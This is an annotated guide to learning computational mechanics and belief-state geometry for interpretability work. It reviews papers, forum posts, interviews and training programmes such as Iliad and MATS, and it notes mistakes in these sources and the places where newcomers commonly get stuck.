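The newer notebook, *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, last changed in July 2025, has the best short derivation for someone trained in statistics or machine learning. It calls causal states by a better name, "predictive states", and proves most of the main properties in a few lines each. Readers need to be comfortable with conditional independence and sufficient statistics. Three things in it are useful to interpretability researchers and hard to find in the physics courses.

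A theorem of Blackwell and Girshick shows that a decision-maker's best strategy needs only a sufficient statistic, whatever the loss function, so causal states aren't tied to the logarithmic loss used to train language models. There is also a one-sentence account of why an observer of a small generator needs belief states.

The last is the information bottleneck, a method for choosing a summary when memory is limited. It looks for the summary R that maximises

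**I[R; future] − β I[R; past]**

where β is the price of memory. The notebook says that the summary becomes sufficient as β goes to infinity. With the formula written this way it happens as β goes to zero, because memory is then almost free. Readers who meet the method elsewhere will often find β attached to the other term, which reverses the direction.

There are no exercises apart from a passing question about when the states of a Markov chain fail to match its predictive states one to one. This happens when two states have identical rows in the transition matrix, because they then imply the same future and so are one predictive state.

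Shalizi wrote *A Computational Mechanics Reading List* at his students' insistence at the 1998 summer school. It is too old to cover belief geometry, but its frank comments save time. Cover and Thomas is "the only book on information theory you will ever need". Daniel Upper's 1997 thesis on generalised hidden Markov models is "over two hundred pages of theorem-proof, theorem-proof", so it is for people who need the foundations of these models and can't find them elsewhere. The list accompanied two lectures. *Computational Mechanics Lectures* has PostScript (an old file format) notes for the first, on causal states and their optimality. Shalizi thought the second, on estimating states from data, "wasn't nearly so good", and did not put it online.

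### An order for the foundational papers

Reading the foundational papers in chronological order is a mistake. "Inferring Statistical Complexity", Crutchfield and Young's 1989 paper, covers causal states, machine reconstruction and applications to chaotic maps in four pages. Shalizi calls it "a bit of a hard read" in his list, and it isn't in UC Davis's own reader. A newcomer who starts with it may conclude that the subject is beyond them, when the paper is hard mostly because it is so condensed.

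1. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (2000), by Shalizi and Crutchfield. Take the definitions and the statements of the theorems.

2. Crutchfield and Feldman's *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. The course uses it in several lectures across both quarters. Take the block entropy curve, and leave transient information until finite contexts become important.

3. Crutchfield's notes on mixed states, followed by *Divergent Predictive States* up to the construction of the mixed-state presentation. Take the procedure for turning a generator into a predictor, and keep Grassberger's objection in mind when the dimensions appear.

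4. The paper by Shai and colleagues on transformers. A reader can follow it at this point, and it is better to reach it early than to finish the physics first.

5. The full paper by Shalizi and Crutchfield, about 60 journal pages. Take the proofs and the exact assumptions. Someone who doubts that a result applies to a network with ten tokens of context needs to know what the theorem requires, and the summary is too brief for that. Shalizi's list notes that the three optimality proofs first came out in a shorter paper, "Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States", which runs to nine pages but spends some of them criticising another measure of complexity.

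6. Crutchfield and Young, for the history. By now the four pages should be readable, and they show how the idea grew out of experiments on chaotic systems.

Two papers by Crutchfield can replace the sixth step. "The Calculi of Emergence" (1994) sets out the whole programme over 44 pages. "Is Anything Ever New?" makes the same argument without the technical details, and Shalizi describes it as "comprehensible to architects and trustees". Neither is necessary for work on transformers. The papers on reverse machines, such as "Time's Barbed Arrow", can wait until the reader needs the excess entropy of a process whose block entropies converge slowly.

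### What the physicists leave out

Neither the lectures in the 2025 roadmap nor the articles in the course reader cover neural networks, probes, residual streams or training. A student could finish both quarters without hearing why a vector of activations might represent a belief. The projects are a possible exception, since students choose their own.

Finite contexts get more attention, but under another name. Physicists usually treat the first few symbols as a delay while the observer synchronises, and then study what happens afterwards. For a transformer with a window of ten tokens, the delay may be most of the experiment. The nearest tool in the courses is the transient information:

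**T = Σ [E + hL − H(L)]**

The sum starts at L = 0. Each term is the total extra loss, above the entropy rate, that a perfect predictor will still incur after L symbols. For the Golden Mean Process, only the first term is above zero, so T is 0.252 bits. For the Even Process, the terms shrink slowly and T is 3.17 bits. Lecture 18 covers T and is worth revisiting after a first experiment.

The largest gap in courses in this tradition is the geometry of beliefs. They draw machines as circles and arrows, which works for four states but not for a fractal. Crutchfield's 2017 slides show countable, fractal and continuous sets of causal states on one slide, then return to finite machines. Distances, planes and weighted averages in the simplex hardly matter for drawing a state diagram, but a linear probe depends on all of them. A learner can make up for this by plotting the beliefs of Mess3 before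 watching lecture 27, then working out where the states of each construction in the lectures would lie in the triangle.

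## Posts and interviews written for alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have written their own introductions to computational mechanics. These start from language models and are much shorter than the physicists' courses, but none is complete. Shai and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel began an introductory series in 2022, and Shai was still planning a general primer in April 2024. Simplex (2025) promised "more thorough explainers" in July 2025. For now, a newcomer has to combine several pieces, most of which contain one or two small mistakes that can waste an afternoon.

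### The 2022 sequence

The series appeared on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Its stated aim, on the page *Introduction to Computational Mechanics*, is to cover the formalism and its conceptual and philosophical points. In *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai (2022) start with a million bits of mystery data from the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, then look for a number that would measure the data's structure.

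They try two measures, Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Here the program has to store about 333,333 random bits, so noise takes up almost all of its length. Shannon entropy, applied to single symbols, can't distinguish the string from coin tosses. Half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so both have an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. The two failures are easy to remember, and anyone who can read a few lines of Python can follow the argument.

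In the comments, Adam Scherlis objected to the heading "Standard measures of information theory do not work". He pointed out that the standard approach is to use cross-entropy to score a model's prediction of each bit given the earlier bits, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-3. On the mystery string, the best model identifies the current position in the cycle and has an average loss of 1/3 of a bit per symbol. A model that always gives 50-50 odds has a loss of one bit. A model that predicts 011 repeating forever, giving the random bit a 99% chance of being 1, has an average loss of 1.11 bits.

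Another commenter, Richard Ngo, noted that a language model's loss depends on the model and the data distribution as well as on the string. He thought there could be a measure more principled than that loss and more sensible than the two in the post. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the first posts were only background and that he meant them as an ode to information theory. Shai had wanted more academic caveats, but Gietelink Oldenziel had left them out to keep the post short. He added a clarifying note at the top and left the heading unchanged.

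Scherlis was right about the heading, as the post's numbers show. Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai split the Kolmogorov complexity into 1.58 bits for the position in the cycle and a third of a million bits for the noise. Those are E and hL, the two parts of the block entropy of a long word, so ordinary information theory does separate structure from noise once one looks beyond single symbols. The entropy rate of this process is 1/3 of a bit, which is the right amount of randomness, so they are wrong to blame the "Shannon Entropy rate" in their summary. A loss of 1/3 of a bit still doesn't show how much a predictor must remember to achieve it. Causal states do show this, but neither this post nor the next one gets to them.

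The second post, *Entropy Scaling And Intrinsic Memory*, uses the same string and counts how often words of increasing length occur. The words 000 and 111 never occur, so a coin, even a biased one, could not have produced the string. The uncertainty about the next bit is 1 bit with no context. It falls to 0.918, 0.667 and 0.333 bits with one, two and three bits of context, and more context does not reduce it further. The post shows this with histograms and graphs, so it suits readers who find the formula for block entropy too abstract. It also quotes estimates of the entropy rate of English, which range from 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character depending on the method.

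Its last part, on memory, is unreliable. The post treats h(L) as a measure of "apparent physical memory", but a fair coin has no memory and its h(L) is 1 bit at every length. Excess entropy fits that description, and the "encrypted" memory mentioned beside it corresponds to crypticity. One sentence also pairs a memory of L − 1 symbols with h(L − 1), when it should use h(L), as the sentence before it does. A commenter added that word frequencies can't define randomness, because a fixed program can print a string in which every word has the right frequency.

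### The April 2024 post and its comments

Shai and colleagues announced their transformer result on LessWrong in April 2024, a month before the paper. The post is still the best starting point for someone from machine learning, because it works through one small process in full. The process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer who doesn't know its current state sees a 1. One state always emits a 1 and another emits a 1 half the time, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from the first. If the next bit is also a 1, only one path is possible, and the observer knows the state from then on. If it is a 0, two equally likely paths remain. A reader who draws these paths as a tree has built most of a mixed-state presentation before having to learn the term.

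The post leaves the update rule as an exercise and doesn't define causal states or the ε-machine. It describes a generator's hidden states as sets of sequences that constrain the future in particular ways, which is true of causal states but not of hidden states in general. It also says that belief updating always leads to a set of beliefs with the same structure as the generator. That holds for the worked example but not for Mess3, the process in the main experiment, whose observer never synchronises. The paper by Shai and colleagues is the better guide for repeating the experiment, as it gives one attention head per layer where the post gives four. The paper also shows a case in which the beliefs are spread over several layers, which the post mentions only as a limitation.

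A few exchanges in the long comment thread are worth finding. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, first told readers to be less excited, arguing that the fractal was largely an artifact of the plotting. Shai explained that a single linear map takes the activations directly to the fractal, and Wentworth withdrew the objection. Wentworth and David Lorell then tried to compute the fractal themselves and got a different picture, because the post hadn't given the values of α and x. Shai supplied the values and added them to a footnote.

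Their equations give the belief about the state behind the next symbol, whereas the paper's give the belief about the state the machine has just entered. The thread doesn't mention this difference. In Mess3 it sends every point through one extra transition, which shrinks the whole figure by 15% towards the centre. After an endless run of As, the probability of state 1 is 0.891 instead of the paper's 0.989. The shape is the same, so a learner may notice the difference only when comparing numbers.

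Readers who know statistics will get more from a comment about a coin of unknown bias. Forecasting the next toss requires only the number of heads and tails so far, so all four orderings of three heads and one tail give the same forecast. This count exists only in the predictor, so the commenter finds the word "state" misleading and prefers "sufficient statistic". Another long comment, generated by Claude 3 Opus, describes belief states as a network's "true features". Newcomers should skip it, since Shai later said in the AXRP interview that equating the two would be a mistake.

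### Wentworth and Lorell on the fractal

Wentworth and Lorell published their own explainer the day after the announcement. It draws the Sierpinski triangle with a chaos game, which starts from any point and repeatedly applies one of the three shrinking maps at random, plotting each result. It then shows that an observer's belief updates are also a chaos game. The explainer includes animations, needs almost no mathematics, and is the quickest way to see why Mess3 produces a fractal.

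Wentworth and Lorell find it surprising that the probabilities form a fractal, but not that the network contains it. They argue that any system that tracks the probabilities correctly will have the fractal, so finding it in the residual stream shows only that the network represents those probabilities linearly. They were more excited by the reverse procedure, in which a researcher would search a network trained on real data for self-similar sets of activations, then use them to infer which hidden variables the network tracks. Levinson's search for simplices in Gemma-2-9B is a later attempt at something similar. One commenter asked whether a network would still track beliefs if it lacked the capacity to do so. Another guessed that it would exploit independence between the hidden variables, and the experiment with five parallel processes later found this.

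The explainer leaves out causal states and has one wrong number. It gives the probability that state A emits an A as 90%, but the correct figure is 85%. The 90% is the probability that the machine stays in its current state.

### The AXRP interview

The opening of the September 2024 AXRP episode is the best spoken introduction to the subject. The host, Daniel Filan, repeatedly restates what he has understood, and Shai and Riechers correct or extend it. He first asks whether there is anything here beyond Bayes' theorem, a doubt many statisticians will share. Riechers replies, "What are you doing Bayesian inference over?" An observer can use Bayes' rule to update, but she first has to know which differences between pasts matter. This also answers Scherlis better than the reply he received in 2022.

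The guests say plainly which parts of the theory matter for neural networks. Riechers considers the ε-machine less important there than the mixed-state presentation, which doesn't require a stationary process. This is useful to know for anyone stuck on the optimality theorems. The guests also compare the theory with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models with particular parameters learn. Computational mechanics instead starts with the data and the ideal predictor, regardless of the model.

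According to Riechers, a process won't produce a fractal if its smallest generator is unifilar, and generally will if it isn't. The Simple Nonunifilar Source is an exception. Its smallest generator isn't unifilar, but after a 0, an observer's beliefs about its state form a single sequence of points that approaches one end of a line.

The interview is also a good source of project ideas. Shai describes a test of abstraction in which a network trains on two processes with the same hidden structure, one written in As and Bs and the other in Xs and Ys. The researcher then gives the network histories that mix the two alphabets, which it never saw in training. If it still predicts well, it has learned the shared structure, and the two belief geometries should line up in the residual stream. If it learned the processes separately, the geometries might lie in perpendicular subspaces.

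The interview includes no worked calculations, so it can't replace doing them by hand. For readers who prefer a lecture, *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (Shai, 2024) presents the transformer results. Shai gave the talk at a Topos Institute seminar in July 2024.

### The Dovetail explainer

A participant in the Dovetail Research Fellowship wrote the closest thing to the missing primer. The explainer begins with a weather forecaster who has only historical averages, then adds recent measurements, and finally infers from a sudden drop in pressure that a storm is coming. The second example is English text written as 0s and 1s. A reader has seen the bits for a space, a "q" and the first seven bits of another letter, and the last bit decides whether that letter is "t" or "u". If the reader has kept track of the position within the byte, they can be almost certain it is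 "u".

It then defines causal states, shows how they work in the Golden Mean Process and compares them with the wasteful three-state predictor described earlier. It also covers entropy rate, excess entropy and crypticity. Its next example has two hidden states but three causal states, because the observer can be sure of either hidden state or unsure between them. This example is a helpful step between unifilar machines and Mess3, and few other introductions include one like it. An appendix gives sound proofs that ε-machines are unifilar and that the belief states of Mess3 are its causal states.

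The explainer is less reliable on language models. A footnote describes them as approximate ε-machines whose causal states are the final layer's activations. But a transformer can most easily drop distinctions that matter only for later tokens in its final layer, as happened in the experiment with two random bits and their XOR. An ε-machine also computes each new state from the previous state and the latest symbol, whereas a transformer doesn't pass its final-layer vector to the next position. A transformer is closer to a mixed-state presentation spread over several layers.

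The author also calls ε-machines the "targets of learning", on the assumption that the learner favours simple models, but ordinary next-token training has no explicit penalty for extra memory. The author takes the 2024 experiment as evidence that current AI systems model the processes behind their training data, including human thought. The experiment used tiny transformers and artificial sequences, so it gives little support for such a broad claim.

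The explainer says that predicting Mess3 perfectly requires the whole history, which can't be compressed. It then explains how to group similar beliefs when a small error is acceptable, which is the more useful lesson for neural networks. It measures the distance between two beliefs as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of futures. According to a footnote, the points at a fixed distance from a belief form a regular hexagon. This is correct if only the next symbol counts, but longer words such as BA add more sides.

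The author left three topics for a possible second part: reconstruction from data, machines that run in both directions, and transducers, which turn inputs into outputs. Crutchfield's 2001 exercises are a gentle introduction to reconstruction. The main source on transducers is Barnett and Crutchfield's paper on input-output processes, but it is written for physicists.

### Two pieces from 2025

A walkthrough of the transformer paper, posted by an applicant to MATS, is the best companion for someone writing code. It gives the Mess3 belief after each symbol of an example sequence and the loss at each step of another. An ideal predictor's average loss is about 0.83 nats per symbol, a useful target for a first training run. The applicant also argues that the fractal should appear in the final layer because the beliefs can be worked out from the output probabilities. This shows that the information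 must be there, but not why a linear probe can find it, since the softmax function, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities, isn't linear.

In its progress report, Simplex explains the ideas behind three of its papers in plain language, for readers who already know the 2024 result. The clearest example involves a predictor trained on 29 coins, with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30. (The report misprints the first as 1/29.) If the current sequence comes from the fair coin, the predictor starts by giving heads the correct probability of 1/2, and its expected loss is 1 bit. After one head, it gives more weight to coins biased towards heads and raises the probability to 0.656, so its expected loss rises to 1.07 bits. The average expected loss reaches about 1.09 bits after two or three tosses, then falls back towards 1 as the evidence builds up. A network's predictions can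 therefore get worse early in a sequence even when it is updating its beliefs correctly.

### Causal states in each piece, and a reading order

The pieces differ most in how they treat causal states. The two 2022 posts end before defining them, and Wentworth and Lorell don't use a definition. Shai gave one in April 2024, but only in a reply to a comment, as a way to build a hidden Markov model from histories. In the interview, Riechers puts the idea as a slogan, "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". Only the Dovetail explainer writes the definition as an equation, compares causal states with other ways of grouping pasts, and proves a result about them.

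A newcomer can follow a conversation with the slogan alone, but needs the equation to determine whether two pasts are equivalent, such as pasts ending in 0 and in 011 in the Even Process.

Readers without much mathematics should start with the opening of the interview, then read Wentworth and Lorell for the pictures. After that, they can work through the example in the April 2024 post with pencil and paper, and read the Dovetail explainer as far as the Golden Mean Process. The second 2022 post is optional.

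Readers who are comfortable with conditional probability and matrices can start with the Dovetail explainer, including its appendix. The April 2024 post comes next. It leaves out the update rule, which is worth deriving before looking it up. Wentworth and Lorell's post can follow, and takes only a few minutes to read. The MATS walkthrough is useful once readers have code to check. The interview is best read after a first experiment, when its project ideas are easier to judge.

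## Taught programmes and research fellowships

Since 2024, newcomers have been able to learn computational mechanics with other people as well as from papers and posts, so they can ask someone when a definition doesn't make sense. The Iliad Intensive, a month-long course on AI alignment, spends one day on the subject. Apart, PIBBSS and Simplex ran a weekend hackathon on it in June 2024. Riechers and Shai mentor research fellows through MATS for about three months at a time.

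### The Iliad Intensive

Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It tried out a research residency with PIBBSS, then developed it into a taught Intensive and a mentored Fellowship, according to Iliad's *Announcing*.

The Intensive normally lasts four weeks. In April 2026 it had 20 modules, one for each weekday. The day runs from 10am to 6pm with breaks, which Iliad counts as about 6.5 hours of learning, close to the most that people can concentrate for. The course mixes lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding, and the organisers thought students liked the exercises and the coding. They tell applicants to expect more mathematics and less code than in ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research.

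Iliad mainly looks for mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April. Applicants did not necessarily need an extensive mathematical background. An organiser told one person that a physics degree and a few proof-based courses would be "sufficient", adding, "Claude can fill in the rest". Another person had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad told them they would probably have got into the April cohort, but warned that later rounds might be more competitive. Students received $5,000 towards travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner on weekdays.

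### The day on computational mechanics

This day was titled "In-Context Learning and Belief State Geometry" in the April timetable and is titled "Computational Mechanics" in the published materials. It starts from the question of what we should expect a neural network to represent if it predicts a fixed process almost perfectly. According to Iliad's summary, the module begins with hidden Markov models (HMMs) and uses them to motivate generalised HMMs (GHMMs).

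It then presents Bayesian inference in two ways. The geometric view shows where an observer's beliefs lie, and the algorithmic view, called the mixed-state presentation (MSP), shows how each symbol moves the observer from one belief to another. For the Even Process, the geometric view is four points on a line segment, and the algorithmic view is the table of transitions among those points. Participants then design their own processes, look at the evidence from transformers, and form hypotheses about how a network builds the geometry and what the network uses it for.

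The summary doesn't mention causal states or the ε-machine. This omission fits Riechers's opinion that the MSP matters more for neural networks, and it makes the day much closer to the interpretability papers than the UC Davis course is, which takes 27 lectures to reach belief states. But a newcomer who wants to know why no other summary of the past predicts better than causal states will still need Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems.

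The step from HMMs to GHMMs is the least familiar part for most people. Iliad motivates it by "minimality and uniqueness", and the Golden Mean Process shows why ordinary HMMs cause trouble here. In its usual machine, state A tosses a coin to decide which symbol to emit. Another machine tosses the coin one step earlier. Its state C always emits a 0 and goes to D. Its state D always emits a 1, then stays in D or goes to C with equal probability:

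```
T′(0) =   0    1         T′(1) =   0    0
          0    0                  1/2  1/2
```

Its stationary distribution is (1/3, 2/3), and the word formula gives every word the same probability as before. For example, 11 has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Both machines have two states, and one state would be too few, because a one-state machine can only emit independent symbols. So this process has two different smallest HMMs.

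The observer's beliefs depend on which one she has in mind. After a 1, she is certain of A in the usual machine, but in the early-toss machine she gives C and D a probability of 1/2 each. After a 0, she is certain of B or of D. A single matrix converts beliefs about A and B into beliefs about C and D:

```
S =  1/2  1/2        T′(x) = S⁻¹ T(x) S
      0    1
```

In the word formula, each S cancels with the S⁻¹ next to it, so the probabilities don't change. S⁻¹ contains a 2 and a −1, so a change of coordinates can easily produce numbers that aren't probabilities. GHMMs allow such numbers, and any two smallest GHMMs of the same process differ only by a change of coordinates like this one.

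If a linear probe recovers the beliefs about A and B, multiplying its output by S recovers the beliefs about C and D equally well. The probe can therefore show the arrangement of beliefs, up to a linear change of coordinates. It can't show which machine produced the data, so its success doesn't mean that the network has found "the" hidden states.

Students need some preparation to cover all this in one day, and the same part of the course provides some of it, with a day on machine-learning engineering and another on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Those two days cover training in PyTorch (a standard Python library for neural networks), the transformer architecture and linear probes. Iliad also expects students to know some information theory before they arrive.

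### Using the materials without the course

Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the April curriculum on 11 May in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that people could study it independently. About 20 people contributed. The materials are in a public Google document with tabs for the modules, and each module includes learning outcomes, prerequisites, a fast track, and suggestions for learning more. The general prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, and some theoretical computer science.

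The course materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. The solutions are useful to someone working alone, particularly because UC Davis restricts its homework notebooks to enrolled students.

The exercise in which participants design their own process is worth copying for independent learners, because it exposes misunderstandings quickly. The learner has to make the matrices for each symbol sum to a valid transition matrix, and has to predict the set of beliefs before plotting it. I would choose a process in which, unlike in Mess3, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol forecast.

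In its post about the release, Iliad reports that the April participants liked the course overall, recommended it, and largely thought it offered something hard to find elsewhere. But the teaching was not consistently as good as the organisers wanted, and some participants doubted the choice of topics. This feedback covers all 20 days and comes from at most 16 people, so it is weak evidence of the quality of this particular day.

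One commenter criticised the materials for repeating a common argument about why agents must behave as if they maximise utility without citing a well-known objection to it. That criticism concerns another part of the course, but the materials are working notes, and Iliad plans to keep revising them. Another commenter had put the document on the reading list for the latest Dovetail fellowship and reported that "people really liked it".

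### The MATS stream

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full-time on a research project with a mentor. MATS plans to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer cohort (*Summer 2026*). Mentors lead separate streams, and Riechers and Shai lead the stream on belief-state geometry.

They don't expect applicants to know the theory. Early in the programme they teach fellows the theoretical and technical background in person, then hold weekly meetings to answer questions, discuss ideas and help with stalled work. According to MATS, the ideal fellow works quickly and has experience either in research, such as a PhD in any field, or in software or machine-learning engineering. Fellows should also be fairly autonomous, since each leads a project of their own choice. An experienced programmer with a modest mathematical background therefore has a better chance here than at Iliad.

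The suggested topics on the MATS page include in-context learning, generalisation to data unlike the training data, how transformers compress their representations, and networks trained by reinforcement learning. Another is testing sparse autoencoders on processes with known belief states, which Simplex had already proposed in a 2024 funding request.

The clearest outcome is the paper by Piotrowski and colleagues on how one layer of attention approximates a belief update. Its statement of contributions records who did what, which is rare for a training programme. Piotrowski, the fellow, discovered the approximate update and ran most of the experiments, with Shai as mentor. Riechers, who like Shai knew computational mechanics well, developed the mathematical theory with both of them. The project manager was Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and interviewed both mentors, Shai and Riechers, in 2024.

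It also took longer than the standard programme. The acknowledgements include thanks to MATS, PIBBSS and others, and to Open Philanthropy, which funded Piotrowski during an extension. MATS offers some fellows six or more extra months, and a newcomer should probably not plan to finish a paper like this one in twelve weeks.

Another paper from a MATS cohort, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), is on a quite different subject. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights trained to change a large model's behaviour using little compute, and in this paper the behaviour was step-by-step reasoning. Simplex lists the paper among its own. So joining a stream run by computational mechanics researchers doesn't guarantee a project that uses much computational mechanics, and an applicant who wants one should say so when discussing projects with the mentors.

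MATS's alumni page for Paul Riechers (spelled "Reichers" there) lists "Founding Simplex" as his outcome. This reflects well on the programme, but he already had a doctorate from Crutchfield's group, so he needed to learn AI safety rather than computational mechanics.

### The June 2024 hackathon

The hackathon took place a few weeks after Shai and colleagues announced their transformer result. It opened with a talk on a Friday evening, and teams worked through the weekend, in Berkeley or online. Riechers and Shai held office hours on both days. Each team handed in a written report and a short video, then presented its work the following Wednesday.

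Participants could choose from a list of open problems, some marked as ready to start. Simplex describes the list as a set of projects for people to pick up independently, with an explanation of why each one matters. Such guidance is useful because someone who has just learned to calculate a belief state usually can't judge whether a problem will take an afternoon or a year.

The projects Simplex itself planned that year varied considerably in difficulty. One was to investigate why transformers trained on the board game Othello represent the board in a particular way. Earlier researchers had failed to read the board with a linear probe that classified each piece as black or white, but succeeded with one that classified it as the current player's or the opponent's. Simplex hoped to explain from theory which quantities a network represents linearly, a question that remains hard.

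A smaller project extends the test of abstraction that Shai described on AXRP, in which a network learns one pattern in two separate alphabets. In this version, the network also sees Cs and Ds during training, but only in unrelated processes. The test is whether it can predict the original pattern when Cs and Ds first appear in it. A small team could build the data in a morning.

Eight teams of one to four people took part. Simplex singles out three projects:

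- One found that networks with too little capacity represent a coarser version of the belief geometry, as the theory predicts.
- One found belief geometry in the hidden states of recurrent networks.
- One tested whether the represented beliefs affect a network's output.

This account comes from a funding request, so it features the successes and doesn't describe the other five projects. The project on recurrent networks has some outside support. Piotrowski and colleagues cite the submission, by K. Pepper, and Riechers and colleagues later found similar geometry in recurrent networks on other processes. A weekend was enough to ask whether beliefs affect the output, and perhaps to get a first answer, but the question needed much more work, as Emneby and colleagues showed two years later.

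### PIBBSS, the Iliad Fellowship and Dovetail

PIBBSS has helped people enter the field. It co-organised the hackathon, ran the pilot residency with Iliad, and supported Shai as an affiliate before he and Riechers founded Simplex. These arrangements give researchers from other sciences time, money and colleagues, but they aren't courses. Shai already knew computational mechanics when he became an affiliate.

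The Iliad Fellowship continues the residency, and Iliad ran its summer 2026 cohort with PrincInt (formerly PIBBSS). Fellows do mentored research in applied mathematics for about three months. The Fellowship is more selective than the Intensive. Iliad looks for people at the level of someone with, or working towards, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but doesn't require the degree. Doing very well in the Intensive is one way to get a place. For autumn 2026, the allowance was $6,000 a month and fellows in London could attend the Intensive's lectures, according to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). The Fellowship covers the whole of Iliad's field, so anyone hoping to work on computational mechanics should first check whether a suitable mentor is available.

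Dovetail is a small group that studies the mathematics of agents. Its fellowship produced the explainer recommended earlier, which is the most useful teaching material from any of these programmes. Writing an explainer is a good project for a learner, because the writer has to prove things that someone running a finished notebook can assume.

### A day, a weekend or three months

A good one-day module can take a prepared student through the belief update and a small MSP by hand, and then through a probe on a network that someone else has trained. An instructor can correct common mistakes on the spot, such as comparing an activation with the belief from one step earlier. Students who go further will spend more time finding bugs and thinking of controls that might show the result to be trivial than training the networks, which are small.

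A weekend is long enough for one experiment with one change to it, such as replacing the transformer with a recurrent network. This format suits people who can already write the training code. They will learn a lot about the process they chose, but a team with a deadline on Sunday evening is likely to skip the comparison with an untrained network, or the test of whether the probe's directions have any effect. Participants who know none of the theory would do better to spend the two days on exercises.

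Full-time work for 10 to 12 weeks is at least 400 hours, over 60 times as long as the Iliad day. The extra time lets a fellow make mistakes and work out what caused them. Piotrowski and colleagues, for example, derived a formula for attention, explained why one head fails on some versions of Mess3, and tested the remedy. A team probably couldn't do all that in a weekend unless it already had the formula.

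I trust these comparisons only as far as common sense supports them. The evidence from the Intensive is participants' opinions, and the evidence from the other programmes is the work people finished. Nearly all of it comes from people whom the organisers selected for mathematical, research or engineering ability, or who volunteered for a weekend of research. Some would have learned the subject anyway. Nobody has compared them with similar people who worked through the same material at home, and there are no published tests of what participants could do before and after. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but that figure covers every subject it offers and doesn't show how much is due to the programme and how much to selection.

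### What is open for 2027

Iliad held Intensives in August, September, October and November 2026, alternating between Berkeley and London. Iliad (2026) also added three Fellowship cohorts to the autumn one, and two of these run into 2027. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and its first autumn cohort, which MATS scheduled for ten weeks, ended on 4 December. MATS pays fellows in the winter cohort $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, but applications for it have closed. This was the position on 5 December 2026:

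| Programme | Dates | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Iliad Fellowship, November cohort | 2 November 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Closed |
| Iliad Fellowship, December cohort | 1 December 2026 to 5 March 2027 | Closed |
| MATS Winter 2027 | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | Closed |
| MATS Summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August 2027 | Open on 17 December 2026 |

Iliad gave no dates for 2027 Intensives in its autumn announcements, so the summer MATS cohort is the next programme with an application date. Mentors can change between cohorts, so an applicant who wants to work on belief geometry should check whether Riechers and Shai are taking fellows that summer.

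## Where newcomers get stuck

Interviews, walkthroughs and comment threads record mistakes people made while learning computational mechanics. There seems to be no study of learners, so nobody knows how common each mistake is, and people who gave up early rarely post about it. People who went on to lead this work made some of these mistakes, so making them doesn't show a lack of ability. A reader who can answer the questions in italics has probably got past these mistakes.

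### What the theory covers

Newcomers can get stuck as soon as they search for "computational mechanics", because a much larger engineering field has the same name. That field uses finite-element methods to calculate how solid objects bend and break. Better search terms are "ε-machine", "causal states" and "belief state geometry". Searching for "mixed state" on its own leads to quantum physics, where the term means something else.

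The right course for this research would cover entropy and hidden Markov models (HMMs). A course called Computational Mechanics that covers meshes, stress and strain is about a different subject with the same name.

Computational mechanics uses Bayes' rule for updating, but it also describes which pasts an observer can safely group together and how much memory the groups require. Statisticians often overlook this addition and suspect, as Filan did on AXRP, that the theory is only Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule works on a list of possibilities that someone has already chosen. An observer could treat every past as a separate case, but with three symbols there are 59,049 pasts of length ten, and the number triples each time the past grows by one symbol.

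Suppose two observers of the Golden Mean Process apply Bayes' rule correctly, one using the two-state machine and the other using a three-state machine that also tracks whether the number of 1s is odd. Once both know their machine's state, their forecasts are equally good, but the second observer stores 0.61 bits more. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal that this extra memory is unnecessary.

Some newcomers also believe that the theory applies only to data from an HMM, which Riechers calls "a common misconception". The data could come from a grammar or a set of differential equations. The theory describes what an observer must remember to predict the data, and that description always takes the form of an HMM, though it may need infinitely many states. Shai adds that data with no natural order, such as positions on an Othello board, become sequences once someone tokenizes them for a transformer.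 The misconception is understandable, because the best-known experiments all use data from small HMMs. Researchers choose these so that they can calculate the observer's exact beliefs.

*A program repeatedly picks a random whole number n, with no upper limit, and prints n 0s followed by n 1s. No finite HMM can generate this output. Does the theory still apply?* Yes, but the process has infinitely many causal states, because an observer has to count the 0s to know how many 1s will follow.

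A theory of dynamics can apply to feedforward transformers, with each token as one time step. Shai and Riechers both thought at first that it couldn't. Shai had more to unlearn because, as a neuroscientist, he had assumed that intelligent behaviour needed recurrent connections.

Newcomers can easily slip back into treating a network's layers as steps in time, even after learning that they aren't. Filan guessed that the last layer holds what matters for the next token, the layer before it holds what matters for the token after that, and so on. Riechers replied that a network with N layers could then model only processes of Markov order N. More exactly, it could keep only the distinctions between beliefs that show up in forecasts of the next N symbols. The Even Process, for example, has infinite Markov order, but its four beliefs each give a different forecast for the next symbol.

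The objection is partly right, because the architecture limits how a network can update its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trace a transformer's intermediate fractals to such limits.

*A four-layer transformer reads ten symbols. How many belief updates should its activations reflect, four or ten?* Ten, one for each symbol.

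### Generators, predictors and forecasts

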